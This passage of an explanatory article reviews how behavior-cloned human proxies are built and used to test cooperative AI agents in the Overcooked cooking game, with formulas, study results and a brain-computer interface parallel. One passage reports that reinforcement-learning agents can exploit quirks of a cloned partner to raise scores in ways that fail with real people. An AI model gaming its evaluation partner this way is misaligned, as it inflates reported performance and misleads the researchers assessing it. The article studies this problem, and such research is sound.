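# Static human proxies and human partners who learn and adapt

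## How a fixed human proxy is built and used

A human proxy is a simulated partner that stands in for a person while researchers train or test an AI agent meant to work with people. The usual training method, reinforcement learning, improves an agent by trial and error over millions of moves, far more than volunteers could reasonably play. Tests with people are also slow and expensive. Researchers therefore record some human play, fit a model to the recordings and use the model in place of a person. In most published work, the model doesn't change after that. People, however, learn, settle into habits with a partner and get tired, so an agent's score with a fixed proxy may not match its score with a person.

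### The cooking game

Much of the research uses Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it to test coordination, and many later studies use their method for making a proxy.

Two players act as chefs in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while it cooks, move the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players the same 20 points, whoever did the work. At every timestep, each player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front (for example, to pick up an onion or fill a pot). A round in Carroll and colleagues' simulations lasts 400 timesteps.

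The five original kitchens pose different problems:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a separate area. One has a short walk from the onions to the pots, the other a short walk from the pots to the serving counter.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Players who walk in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither player can serve a soup alone.
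- Counter Circuit is a longer loop. A player can carry every onion the whole way round, but passing onions across the middle counter is faster.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the game has changed. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, point out that a newer version lets players start cooking before all the ingredients are in the pot. Starting early produces a worthless soup, which makes the game much harder to learn.

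### Policies, self-play and best response

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_P$ the partner's, the team's expected score over a round of $H$ timesteps is

$$S(\pi_A, \pi_P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t^A, a_t^P)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen at time $t$, $a_t^A$ and $a_t^P$ are the two players' actions, and $R$ is the shared reward. The score belongs to the pair. An agent has no score of its own in this game, only a score with a given partner.

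A best response to a partner is a policy $\pi$ that maximizes $S(\pi, \pi_P)$, where $\pi_P$ is the partner's policy. Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself, so it looks for a policy with a high $S(\pi, \pi)$ instead. An agent that always walks clockwise around Coordination Ring can do very well with its copy, which also walks clockwise, but it collides with a person who prefers the other direction.

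Self-play has produced very strong players of Go and other competitive games without meeting this difficulty. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 points to both players, but both get 1 because the person makes a mistake. A partner's errors lower the agent's score in a cooperative game, so training has to account for what partners actually do.

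### From recordings to a proxy

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and recorded them playing together for about 1,200 timesteps at a time. After removing incomplete recordings and the weakest play, they had 17 recordings from Asymmetric Advantages, 16 each from Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 15 from Counter Circuit and 12 from Forced Coordination. They randomly divided each kitchen's recordings into two groups, then split each recording by player, which gave about 36,000 timesteps of individual play per kitchen across both groups.

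This is a small amount of data for a neural network. To help the model generalize, the researchers described each situation $s$ with 64 hand-made features, $\phi(s)$, instead of giving the model the full state of the kitchen. These features include the player's own position and orientation, the relative position of the other player, and the relative positions of the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispensers and serving counter. They also include a separate entry for the nearest pot in each condition (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking, ready). A network with two hidden layers of 64 units turns the features into six probabilities, one per action.

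The training method is behavior cloning: supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions. The researchers adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for $N$ recorded actions is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid \phi(s_i)\big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the action the person took in situation $s_i$. If the model gave that action a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.69 to the sum, and at a probability of 0.05 it adds about 3.0. Guessing evenly among the six actions would give an average of about 1.79. The formula does not include points scored in the game, so the loss is lower when the model predicts what people do, including their mistakes.

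The loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities match how often the recorded players took each action in situations with the same features. If half the players standing on the same tile and facing the same way turned left and the other half turned right, the ideal model chooses left or right with equal probability, and chooses again each time the situation recurs. So even if each player was consistent, the proxy is a blend of them and may not resemble any one of them over a whole round.

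Cloned models also sometimes repeat one action without effect, for instance when two of them keep walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a hand-written rule that makes the proxy take a random action if it has been stuck in the same position for three or more timesteps. Mahlau and colleagues trace the problem to the recordings, in which 58% of all actions are "stay still". They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step.

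Other researchers have fixed this differently. Mahlau and colleagues kept the random-action rule and also stopped the proxy from choosing to stay still, as an earlier method called PECAN had done. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) deleted the timesteps at which both players stood still and gave rare actions more weight in the loss. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a proxy the same way, but with their own recordings and a larger network, and found the rule unnecessary. Scores that two papers report with "the human proxy" may therefore come from partners that move quite differently.

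Carroll and colleagues trained five models on each half of the data, with different random seeds, and picked one from each half by hand. They called the first BC and the second H_Proxy, and chose them so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher, because they expected a real person to outperform an imitation. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models performed about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which makes them poorer proxies for people in those two kitchens.

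### Three degrees of fixedness

A proxy can be fixed to different degrees, depending on how much of the past can influence its next action.

A proxy with no memory is static. Its action depends only on the current state, $\pi(a \mid s_t)$. It can still react to the agent, because the agent's position is part of the state, and it will walk around an agent standing in its way if the recorded players did so. But it treats an agent that has blocked it ten times the same as one that has just arrived. The Carroll proxy is of this type, except for its random-action rule, which depends on the last few timesteps.

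A proxy with memory within a game chooses its action based on everything that has happened so far in the round: $\pi(a \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$, where each past action $a_i$ includes both players' moves. Its parameters are frozen, and its memory starts empty each round. If the agent tends to walk clockwise, such a proxy could detect this and give way for the rest of the round, but it would have to detect it again in the next one. Strouse and colleagues trained one version of their agent with frozen partners, some with a recurrent memory and some without.

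An adaptive proxy learns across rounds. In round $k$ it plays the policy $\pi_k$, which depends on what the agent did in rounds 1 to $k-1$. People can also learn this way. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which people who played with an AI partner gradually took over more of the deliveries over the rounds, although the team's score hardly changed.

Researchers usually assume that a partner has no memory. Mahlau and colleagues say it is standard to model other players as having a static strategy that depends only on the state of the environment. Carroll and colleagues made the same assumption and listed "humans who learn" among the things that future models should capture.

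The assumption is popular partly because it makes training much simpler. If the partner is a static proxy with policy $\pi_{BC}$, the agent can treat it as a piece of the kitchen. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and the partner does $b$. From the agent's side the game then follows

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_{BC}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

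which is an ordinary one-player problem with fixed rules. A partner with memory adds something that the agent cannot see directly, namely what the partner remembers. A partner that learns across rounds changes the rules themselves, partly in response to the agent.

### Training partner and test partner

The recipe produces two models with separate uses. One of them, BC, is a training partner. Carroll and colleagues placed it in the game as just described and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent called PPO_BC, which is an approximate best response to BC. In four of the five kitchens, they had to start with self-play and phase in BC gradually, because agents that trained with a competent partner from the start tended to let it do the cooking and never learned to play. The exception was Forced Coordination, where an idle agent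 earns nothing.

H_Proxy is a test partner built from recordings that neither BC nor PPO_BC used. Researchers pair it with finished agents to see how they score. Strouse and colleagues call this kind of test a cheap substitute for tests with people, and used it to decide which agents to pair with human players. They also split their data in half and built a model from each half, one for training agents and the other for testing them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did the same with the 2019 recordings and used the better model for testing.

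The practice remains common. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a PPO_BC agent as a baseline and a held-out cloned model as an automatic test, and *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports scores with a cloned partner in the five standard kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use the 2019 recordings and a network with two layers of 64 units, but put 70% of the data in the training split. That leaves five recordings per kitchen for the test proxy, and only three in Forced Coordination. They also tested their agents with 73 people, which guards against relying too heavily on such a small sample.

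### What happened in simulation

Carroll and colleagues paired several kinds of agent with H_Proxy in all five kitchens, averaging scores over 100 rounds and five training seeds. The self-play agents and the agents from population-based training had learned without human data. In population-based training, three agents learned together while altered copies of the best replaced the worst. They also tested PPO_BC, and the BC model itself in the role of the agent. For reference, they trained another agent directly with H_Proxy, the same partner used in the test, and called its score the "gold standard".

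The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with themselves and much worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the BC model, which only imitates people. PPO_BC did better than all of these and came closer to the gold standard, but generally fell short of it. Part of the self-play agents' drop was unavoidable, because the proxy plays less well than they do. But the gold-standard agent scored far higher with the same partner, so the proxy's lack of skill cannot explain the whole drop.

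The agents' habits explain much of the rest. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. When the partner began filling the bottom pot, the self-play agent stood waiting for a soup from the top one. PPO_BC, which had trained with a partner that used both pots, learned to use both.

This result may have little to do with BC's resemblance to people. The BC model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider variety of situations, and PPO_BC may have gained mainly from that variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, in part because population-based training should also make agents robust, yet it did not help. This argument is weaker than it seems because their population had only three members. Strouse and colleagues, whose population of 32 clearly outperformed self-play, suggest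 that such a small group may have lost its diversity. The simulation shows that training with BC helps an agent play with H_Proxy, but not how much of the help comes from BC being human-like.

### Why the same kind of model on both sides favors some agents

BC and H_Proxy are trained on different recordings, so an agent isn't tested with the exact partner it trained with. But the two models share a pool of players, a set of features, a network design, a loss and a rule for getting unstuck. Neither can respond to anything that the 64 features leave out, and if this method distorts human behavior, it will tend to do so in the same way in both models.

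An agent trained with one cloned model can have an advantage when paired with another, such as H_Proxy. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that an agent can influence its training partner by changing what the partner observes, and that reinforcement learning will reward it for triggering high-scoring behavior. For instance, the agent might learn to hold on to an onion until the partner stands on a particular tile and faces a particular way. If that trick depends on a quirk of cloned models, it may work with H_Proxy and fail with a person. Self-play agents get no comparable advantage because they have never trained with a cloned model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that BC is probably closer to H_Proxy than to a real human. Their study with real users showed the same trend, but less strongly.

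Training with a model similar to the proxy helps, but the advantage has limits, and a better method can outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning program that searched for good moves by using BC to predict its partner's actions. With H_Proxy as the actual partner, the program often got stuck in endless loops, because every player in that experiment always chose its most probable action. Small differences between BC and H_Proxy were enough to ruin its play. Strouse and colleagues found that an agent trained with a varied population of self-play partners, without any human data, scored higher with their H_Proxy than an agent trained with a cloned model.

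### The level gap and the rank gap

The proxy-human gap, the difference between results with a proxy and results with people, can take two forms. A *level gap* occurs when an agent scores higher or lower with the proxy than with people. A *rank gap* occurs when one agent outscores another with the proxy but scores lower than it with people.

The two are connected. Write $S(\pi, H)$ for an agent's score with the proxy, $S(\pi, P)$ for its average score with people, and $G(\pi) = S(\pi, H) - S(\pi, P)$ for its level gap. For any two agents,

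$$S(\pi_1, P) - S(\pi_2, P) = \big[S(\pi_1, H) - S(\pi_2, H)\big] - \big[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\big].$$

If every agent has the same level gap, the proxy ranks the agents correctly, however wrong its scores are. The order reverses when the agent that scores higher with the proxy has a level gap that exceeds the other's by more than its lead. Suppose one agent scores 160 with the proxy and another scores 140. If the first scores 50 points lower with people and the second only 10 points lower, the second is the better partner for people, 130 to 110.

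A large level gap is therefore acceptable when a proxy is used to choose between methods, as long as the gap is about equal for all of them. It may not be equal, because BC and H_Proxy are made with the same recipe. An agent that trained with BC may gain points with H_Proxy that it would not gain with people, which would enlarge its level gap but not that of a self-play agent. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares people with cloned models in three of the kitchens, measuring the share of deliveries and of onion placements that a player handles. The models' games do not cover the full range of the people's games, and the paper concludes that scores with such models cannot give a comprehensive comparison of methods.

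## Why a fixed proxy can misjudge an agent

A proxy misjudges agents when their level gaps differ, and a fixed proxy can cause this in three ways. *Copying error* arises when the proxy acts differently from the recorded players in the same situation. *Averaging error* arises when a single model stands in for people who play differently. *Missing learning* arises because real partners change as they get to know an agent and the proxy does not. More recordings and better training methods can reduce copying error, but they cannot make a static proxy learn.

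### Copying error

Behavior cloning fits a model to situations that came up when people played with people. An AI agent creates other situations, for example by standing at one pot for a long time and blocking it. If no recorded player did this, the model has little relevant training data, and its next move may be one that no person would make. That move can lead to an even less familiar situation, so errors build up over a round. If the model had a 1% chance at each timestep of entering an unfamiliar situation and never returned to familiar ones, only about 2% of 400-timestep rounds would stay familiar throughout.

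Training an agent with the clone makes the problem worse, because reinforcement learning exploits any odd behavior that raises the score. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the clone on those games.

The most visible copying error in Overcooked is idleness. Mahlau and colleagues complain that cloned partners stay at a single point most of the time. This problem is hard to detect from the cross-entropy loss. A model could ignore the kitchen, give "stay still" a probability of 0.58 (its share of the recorded actions) and split the rest evenly among the other five actions. Its average loss would be about 1.36, well below the 1.79 from guessing uniformly, yet it would hardly ever deliver a soup.

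Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, found a way to reduce a similar problem. A neural network normally starts from random weights, which in effect assumes that people act at random until the data show otherwise. Yang and colleagues instead assumed that people play closer to optimally than to randomly. They trained an agent by self-play across a very large range of small kitchens, then used its weights as the starting point for behavior cloning. In one variant, they froze every layer except the last before training on the recordings.

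To compare the clones with a known original, they used a simulated human in place of real people. At each timestep, this hand-written program either waits, with probability 0.5, or picks its next task, plans a route and takes the first step. They recorded the program playing with a copy of itself in 40 kitchens, then tested the clones in five others. Clones that started from random weights never completed a delivery, while those that started from the self-play weights scored much closer to the simulated human.

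The losses showed almost none of this difference. In the five test kitchens, the average was 1.60 for clones that started from random weights, 1.70 for those that started from self-play weights and 1.61 for the variant with frozen layers. The useless clones had achieved a low loss mainly by giving too much probability to waiting. (They also had a harder job than the 2019 clones, since they received the full state of the kitchen instead of hand-made features and had to play in kitchens they had never seen.)

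Agents that trained with the better copies scored highest with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. Agents that trained with the useless clones did worse than self-play agents.

Yang and colleagues used a simulated human instead of real people in these tests, partly to exclude complications such as people's adaptation to the agent. Their experiment therefore shows how a proxy's copying error can shrink while the proxy still doesn't learn. The simulated human follows the same rule in its first game and its thousandth. A perfect copy of it would have no copying error and, with only one player to imitate, no averaging error, but it would still respond to a stubborn agent in round 20 exactly as it did in round 1.

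### Averaging over different people

A cloned model blends the people in its recordings, so it can match a group's average behavior perfectly and still be a poor stand-in for its members. For example, if half the players in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and half always walk counterclockwise, a model that picks a direction at random each time matches the group's average but doesn't behave like any individual player.

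Suppose two agents each play a round in which the players must choose a direction ten times. One agent always walks clockwise. The other starts clockwise and then copies its partner's last choice. With the static model, both agents match their partner five times out of ten on average, because the partner's last choice doesn't predict its next one. With real members of the group, the clockwise agent still averages five matches, but the copying agent averages 9.5 because it can fail to match only on the first choice. The two agents therefore score equally with the proxy, even though one gets nearly twice as many matches with real partners.

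In general, let $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ be the policies of $n$ people and $\bar\pi$ the policy that averages their action probabilities in each situation. The score that matters is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(\pi, \pi_i), \quad\text{but the proxy gives}\quad S(\pi, \bar\pi).$$

The two are equal if the partner makes only one choice. They can differ when a round contains many choices, because each person's choices are related to one another and the proxy's are not.

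Nobody in this example learns or changes, so a separate static model for each person would remove the error completely, but it would not account for people who do change.

### The 2019 study with real people

Carroll and colleagues followed their simulation with a test on 60 people aged 20 to 59, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one kind of agent (a between-subjects design), trained through self-play, through population-based training, or with a cloned partner (PPO_BC). Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order, in rounds of 400 timesteps.

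PPO_BC outscored both other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, found a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). PPO_BC scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). The trend was the same as in simulation, but weaker.

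The researchers offer an explanation, which they call a guess. People can work out how an agent behaves and adjust so that the team does well, while H_Proxy, the cloned test partner, cannot. This helps self-play agents most, because they have rigid habits that a partner needs to work around. PPO_BC gains less because it already fits in with people fairly well. (The printed sentence says that the effects are "not as strong in simulation", but the results and the rest of the argument make it clear that the weaker effects were those with people.)

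Carroll and colleagues describe some apparent cases of *compensation*, in which people change their own behavior to make up for an agent's faults. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents kept trying to carry soup to the counter by one route, even when a person was blocking it and a detour would have taken only one more action. People learned to keep that route clear. In Coordination Ring, these agents kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

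The weaker effect has possible explanations besides compensation. Some of PPO_BC's lead in simulation may have come from the similarity between its training partner and H_Proxy. The researchers attribute PPO_BC's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to a poor cloned model. Compensation would raise the self-play agent's score with people, while errors in the cloned model would lower PPO_BC's. Either would shrink PPO_BC's lead, and the study's average scores cannot separate the two effects. A record of how each team's score changed over time would be a better test.

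There are two other reasons for caution. After the study, the researchers improved the agents' training settings and reran the simulations but not the tests with people, so the two sets of results come from slightly different agents. They also left out 41 games, some because the recording was faulty and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspect that the uncooperative participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would break. A proxy built from games between people would not reproduce this behavior either. When the uncooperative games were included, the effect of agent type was smaller (F(2,250) = 4.10), and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06).

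### A worked example

To see how much compensation could matter, suppose a rigid agent always circles clockwise in Coordination Ring, and a round goes well if its partner does the same. A static proxy picks a direction at random each round, so it matches the agent half the time.

A person also starts with a 0.5 chance of matching. After each mismatch, the person switches to the agent's direction with probability 0.5, and then stays with it. If $p$ is the chance of matching in the first round and $q$ is the chance of switching after a mismatch, the chance of matching in round $k$ is

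$$m_k = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)^{k-1}.$$

A mismatch in round $k$ happens only if the person started in the wrong direction and then failed $k-1$ times to switch. For comparison, a yielding agent, which gives way to its partner, matches 90% of the time with either the proxy or the person.

| Agent and partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid agent, static proxy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
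| Rigid agent, person | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.969 | 0.806 |
| Yielding agent, either partner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the static proxy, the yielding agent leads by 0.4. With people, it leads by only about 0.09 over five rounds, and the rigid agent does better from round four onward. In a longer session, the rigid agent's overall average would pass the yielding agent's in the tenth round. The level gap is zero for the yielding agent and about −0.31 for the rigid one, which accounts for the smaller lead with people.

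A static proxy gives accurate results for the first round, so it may be a suitable test if each person will use the agent only once, and briefly. It becomes misleading when people will use the agent repeatedly.

The size of the error also depends on how fast people learn. If they switched with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, the yielding agent would lead by about 0.24 over five rounds, and the rigid agent would not overtake it until round nine. The example assumes that the rigid agent is predictable. If it changed direction at random, people would have no pattern to learn.

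### A parallel in brain-computer interfaces

Researchers studying brain-computer interfaces have compared fixed recordings with live users more directly. These devices record the activity of neurons, and a program called a decoder turns it into movement, such as that of a cursor on a screen. Researchers can test a decoder on recorded signals (open-loop testing) or have a live user steer with it, watching the cursor and correcting its course (closed-loop testing). The decoder corresponds to the agent, and the recording corresponds to the fixed proxy.

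Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*, tested decoders in both ways with the same monkey. For the open-loop test, they recorded 78 cells in its motor cortex while it moved a cursor by hand to one of eight targets at the corners of a virtual cube. They fitted nine decoders to 16 of the 104 trials. For the other 88, they compared the movement each decoder reconstructed with the hand's actual movement.

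In the closed-loop test, the monkey moved the cursor with its neural activity. The eight targets lay in a circle, 85 mm from the center, and the monkey had 1.75 seconds to reach each one for a reward. The researchers tested three of the decoders, two in each session, and adjusted them so that the cursor moved at about the same average speed with both. Each target appeared 15 times.

One important difference between the decoders was how they handled direction. A motor neuron responds most strongly to movement in one direction, known as its preferred direction. The simplest decoder in the study, the population vector algorithm, adds up the preferred directions of all the cells, each weighted by how active the cell is. Let $v$ be the intended velocity in $d$ dimensions and $p_i$ the preferred direction of cell $i$, and suppose the cell's normalized activity averages $p_i \cdot v$. With $N$ cells,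 the decoded velocity is on average

$$\hat v = M v, \qquad M = \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i p_i^{\top}.$$

If the preferred directions are spread evenly, $M$ leaves $v$ unchanged. If they cluster around one axis, $M$ pulls every movement toward that axis. For example, if $M$ multiplies horizontal movement by 1.5 and vertical movement by 0.5, a user who aims 45 degrees above the horizontal moves the cursor at about 18 degrees. On recorded signals, all of this distortion counts as error. A live user who sees the cursor veer off can aim at about 72 degrees instead, which moves it along the intended line.

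The results fit this account. On recorded signals, accuracy depended most on whether a decoder allowed for unevenly spread preferred directions and on how it smoothed the cursor's path. In live control, the monkey compensated for the directional bias, so smoothing became the largest single difference between decoders. A user can learn to cancel a constant bias by aiming elsewhere, but jitter or delay is probably much harder to correct. The open-loop test therefore underestimated decoders with faults that a user could correct.

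Chase, Schwartz and Kass had already studied this bias in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop performance* (2009). In a talk on decoder design, Srinivasan (2012) cites their work as showing that bias is smaller in closed-loop than in open-loop control, and other researchers' work as showing that overall error is lower too. A later review, *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, concludes that better predictions from recorded data do not necessarily lead to better live control.

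The problem also affects human users. In *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, Willett, Young and colleagues (2019) worked with three participants in a clinical trial. They report that decoders tuned on recordings can fall short in live use, and that a model of how the user corrects the cursor can predict live performance. In *Closed-loop motor imagery EEG simulation for brain-computer interfaces*, Shin, Suma and He (2022) kept a live person in the test and simulated only the brain signal, because recorded data lack the loop in which user and system adapt to each other. They tried their system with 10 people.

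The parallel between testing a decoder on recordings and testing an agent with a static proxy has limits. The Koyama comparison used one monkey. A recording also cannot respond to the decoder, while a static proxy at least responds to the agent's position. Part of a live user's advantage over a recording is moment-to-moment correction, which a good static proxy could imitate. And an Overcooked agent may be rigid in ways that lose points however well the person adapts, whereas a decoder has no plans of its own.

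### When the team's score hides who did the work

A high score with people is also ambiguous if they compensate for the agent's faults. In Counter Circuit, one player can fetch the onions, fill the pot and deliver the soup while the other stands idle, and the team's score doesn't depend on who does the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is Helping Whom?* that people may make up for an idle or inflexible agent in this way, so that the score hides its faults. They propose measuring how much the two players rely on each other's actions, which they call interdependence.

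To compute it, they first translate a recorded game into symbols, using a planning language called STRIPS. They describe each state of the kitchen as a list of true facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter". They describe each action $a$ by the facts that must hold before it, $\text{pre}(a)$, the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false. They then look for pairs of actions by different players, $i$ and $j$, in which the earlier action makes the later one possible:

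$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

If player $j$ puts an onion on the counter and player $i$ picks it up, the two actions form such a pair, with $j$ as the giver and $i$ as the receiver.

Some handovers are pointless, so the researchers count one as *constructive* only if the object ends up as part of the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup. The giver must also not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The researchers also record how often a player starts a possible handover, for example by putting an onion on the counter, and how often the other player ignores it.

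They applied the measure to four kinds of agent, all trained with varied populations of self-play partners: COLE, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). The agents played with a learned human model and with people. Five students took part in a pilot and 31 in the final test. The results for Counter Circuit, where passing onions is optional, were as follows.

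| Agent | Score with learned human model | Score with people | Constructive handovers with people | Handovers started by people that the agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| MEP | 140 | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | 160 | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| FCP | 100 | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |

COLE's average score with people corresponds to almost four soups, which require about 15 onions and dishes. The average game had fewer than two constructive handovers, so the players did most of this work separately. Score and constructive handovers were only weakly correlated across the teams with people in this kitchen (r = 0.19).

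In Forced Coordination, the correlation was strong (r = 0.81), and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation there. But the layout largely guarantees this correlation. Three onions and a dish must cross the counter for each 20-point soup, which makes one handover for every five points. The averages with people follow this ratio closely. COLE, for instance, scored 56.87 with 11.37 constructive handovers. The measure therefore adds little in that kitchen and is most useful where players can choose whether to cooperate.

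A test with a scripted partner shows more clearly how agents respond to help. In Counter Circuit, the script kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to pick up. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and scored nothing. COLE ignored 89% of them but still scored 36 on average, with 0.6 constructive handovers out of a possible 4.4. Soup scores alone would not show that COLE had wasted most of its partner's work. When the researchers added constructive handovers to the training reward of three of the methods, handovers increased but soup scores stayed about the same. This again suggests that the score barely reflects this kind of cooperation.

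The measure doesn't show which player did more. A low count could mean that one player did the work while the other was idle, or that both worked efficiently on their own. To detect compensation, researchers also need to measure each player's share of the work, for example by counting deliveries, and track how that share changes over a session.

The table also shows that the agents ranked differently with people than with the learned model. HSP fell from first with the model to third with people, while COLE rose from a tie for last to first. Compensation alone cannot explain these results, because it would raise scores with people, and all four agents scored lower with people than with the model. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since 23 of the 36 recruits were unfamiliar with Overcooked.

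## How people change during a session: learning, shared conventions and fatigue

Many participants in these studies have never played Overcooked before, but they learn the controls and the recipe within minutes. Over repeated rounds with the same partner, they also settle on shared ways of working, and in a long enough session they get tired. A static proxy doesn't change in any of these ways. How much this difference matters depends on how fast each change happens, how large it is, and whether it helps some agents more than others.

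### Practice with the game

An appendix to *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, which introduces the GAMMA training method, gives direct evidence of learning. The researchers recruited 80 participants through the website Prolific, and each played 60-second rounds with nine kinds of agent in random order. People scored higher the more rounds they had played. About half (49.5%) described themselves as novices at Overcooked, and 17.9% as novices at video games in general, so many had a lot of room to improve.

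Because the agent kept changing, people had very little time to get to know any one agent. Their improvement must have come mostly from practice with the keys, the kitchen and perhaps AI partners in general. Some knowledge of one agent may have carried over to the next, since several of the nine came from closely related training methods. But we can't infer from the trend how well a person would do with a single agent after an hour together.

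In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, by contrast, each person kept the same partner for 20 rounds in Cramped Room. The researchers excluded inactive players, which left 23 people paired with an agent trained through self-play and 18 human pairs. The human pairs delivered more soups as the session went on. The human-agent teams showed no significant change in their total, although the people gradually made a larger share of the deliveries.

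The agent followed the same policy throughout, so this shift must have come from the people. The researchers suggest that people were improving, but that the agent could do most of the work alone, so the improvement didn't show in the total. People also seemed to prefer delivering soups over fetching onions. The payment may have encouraged this, because participants earned a 3-cent bonus for each dish delivered and some may have assumed that only their own deliveries counted.

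A static proxy for these people would have reproduced the flat total but not the change in who did the work. Anyone who compared only total scores would see a good match and might wrongly conclude that people don't change.

The contrast between human pairs and mixed teams calls for some caution because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to them. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

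People do not improve noticeably at every game within a single session. The same researchers also tested Slime Volleyball, a fast two-player game in which each side tries to keep the ball off its own ground. Twenty people played 30 points each against an agent, and 11 human pairs played each other. The researchers used rally length as a rough measure of skill and found little or no improvement. The game requires precise timing and has unintuitive physics, and 30 points is not much practice. A static proxy might be quite accurate for a session like this one.

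Practice also affects the recordings researchers use to build proxies. If a player is clumsy in the first minute and competent in the fifth, a model cloned from the whole recording mixes the two. It may fumble even late in a round, when the real player no longer would. This is a form of averaging error, but it averages over one person's stages of learning instead of over different people.

### Learning the game and learning the partner

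A person whose scores rise may be getting better at the game, getting to know the partner, or both. To see which study designs can separate the two, suppose that a team's expected score is

$$S = a + g(n) + c(m),$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds the person has played in total, $m$ is the number of rounds with the current partner, $g$ is the gain from practice and $c$ is the gain from knowing the partner. Both gains start at zero in the first round.

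| Design | Total rounds, $n$ | Rounds with this partner, $m$ | What a rising score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner every round | 1, 2, 3, … | always 1 | Practice |
| Same partner throughout | 1, 2, 3, … | 1, 2, 3, … | Practice and partner knowledge together |
| One swap after round 6 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 6, then 1 to 6 | Practice and partner knowledge, which the swap separates |

The GAMMA study came close to giving people a new partner every round. The CoGrid study kept the same partners together throughout, so the steady improvement of its human pairs could be due to either kind of learning.

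After a swap, the score in the first round with the new partner differs from that in the first round with the old one only by the gain from practice, $g(7) - g(1)$. The fall in score from round 6 to round 7 is $c(6) - c(1)$, minus the gain from one more round of practice. These calculations assume that the two gains add up and that both partners are equally good. The second assumption often fails with human partners, because the newcomer hasn't practiced.

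In Overcooked, researchers could avoid this problem by swapping in a mirror image of the same agent, such as one that walks counterclockwise around a symmetrical loop instead of clockwise. The two agents would be equally skilled, so any drop in the team's score would come from habits the person had formed with the original.

### How two people settle on a convention

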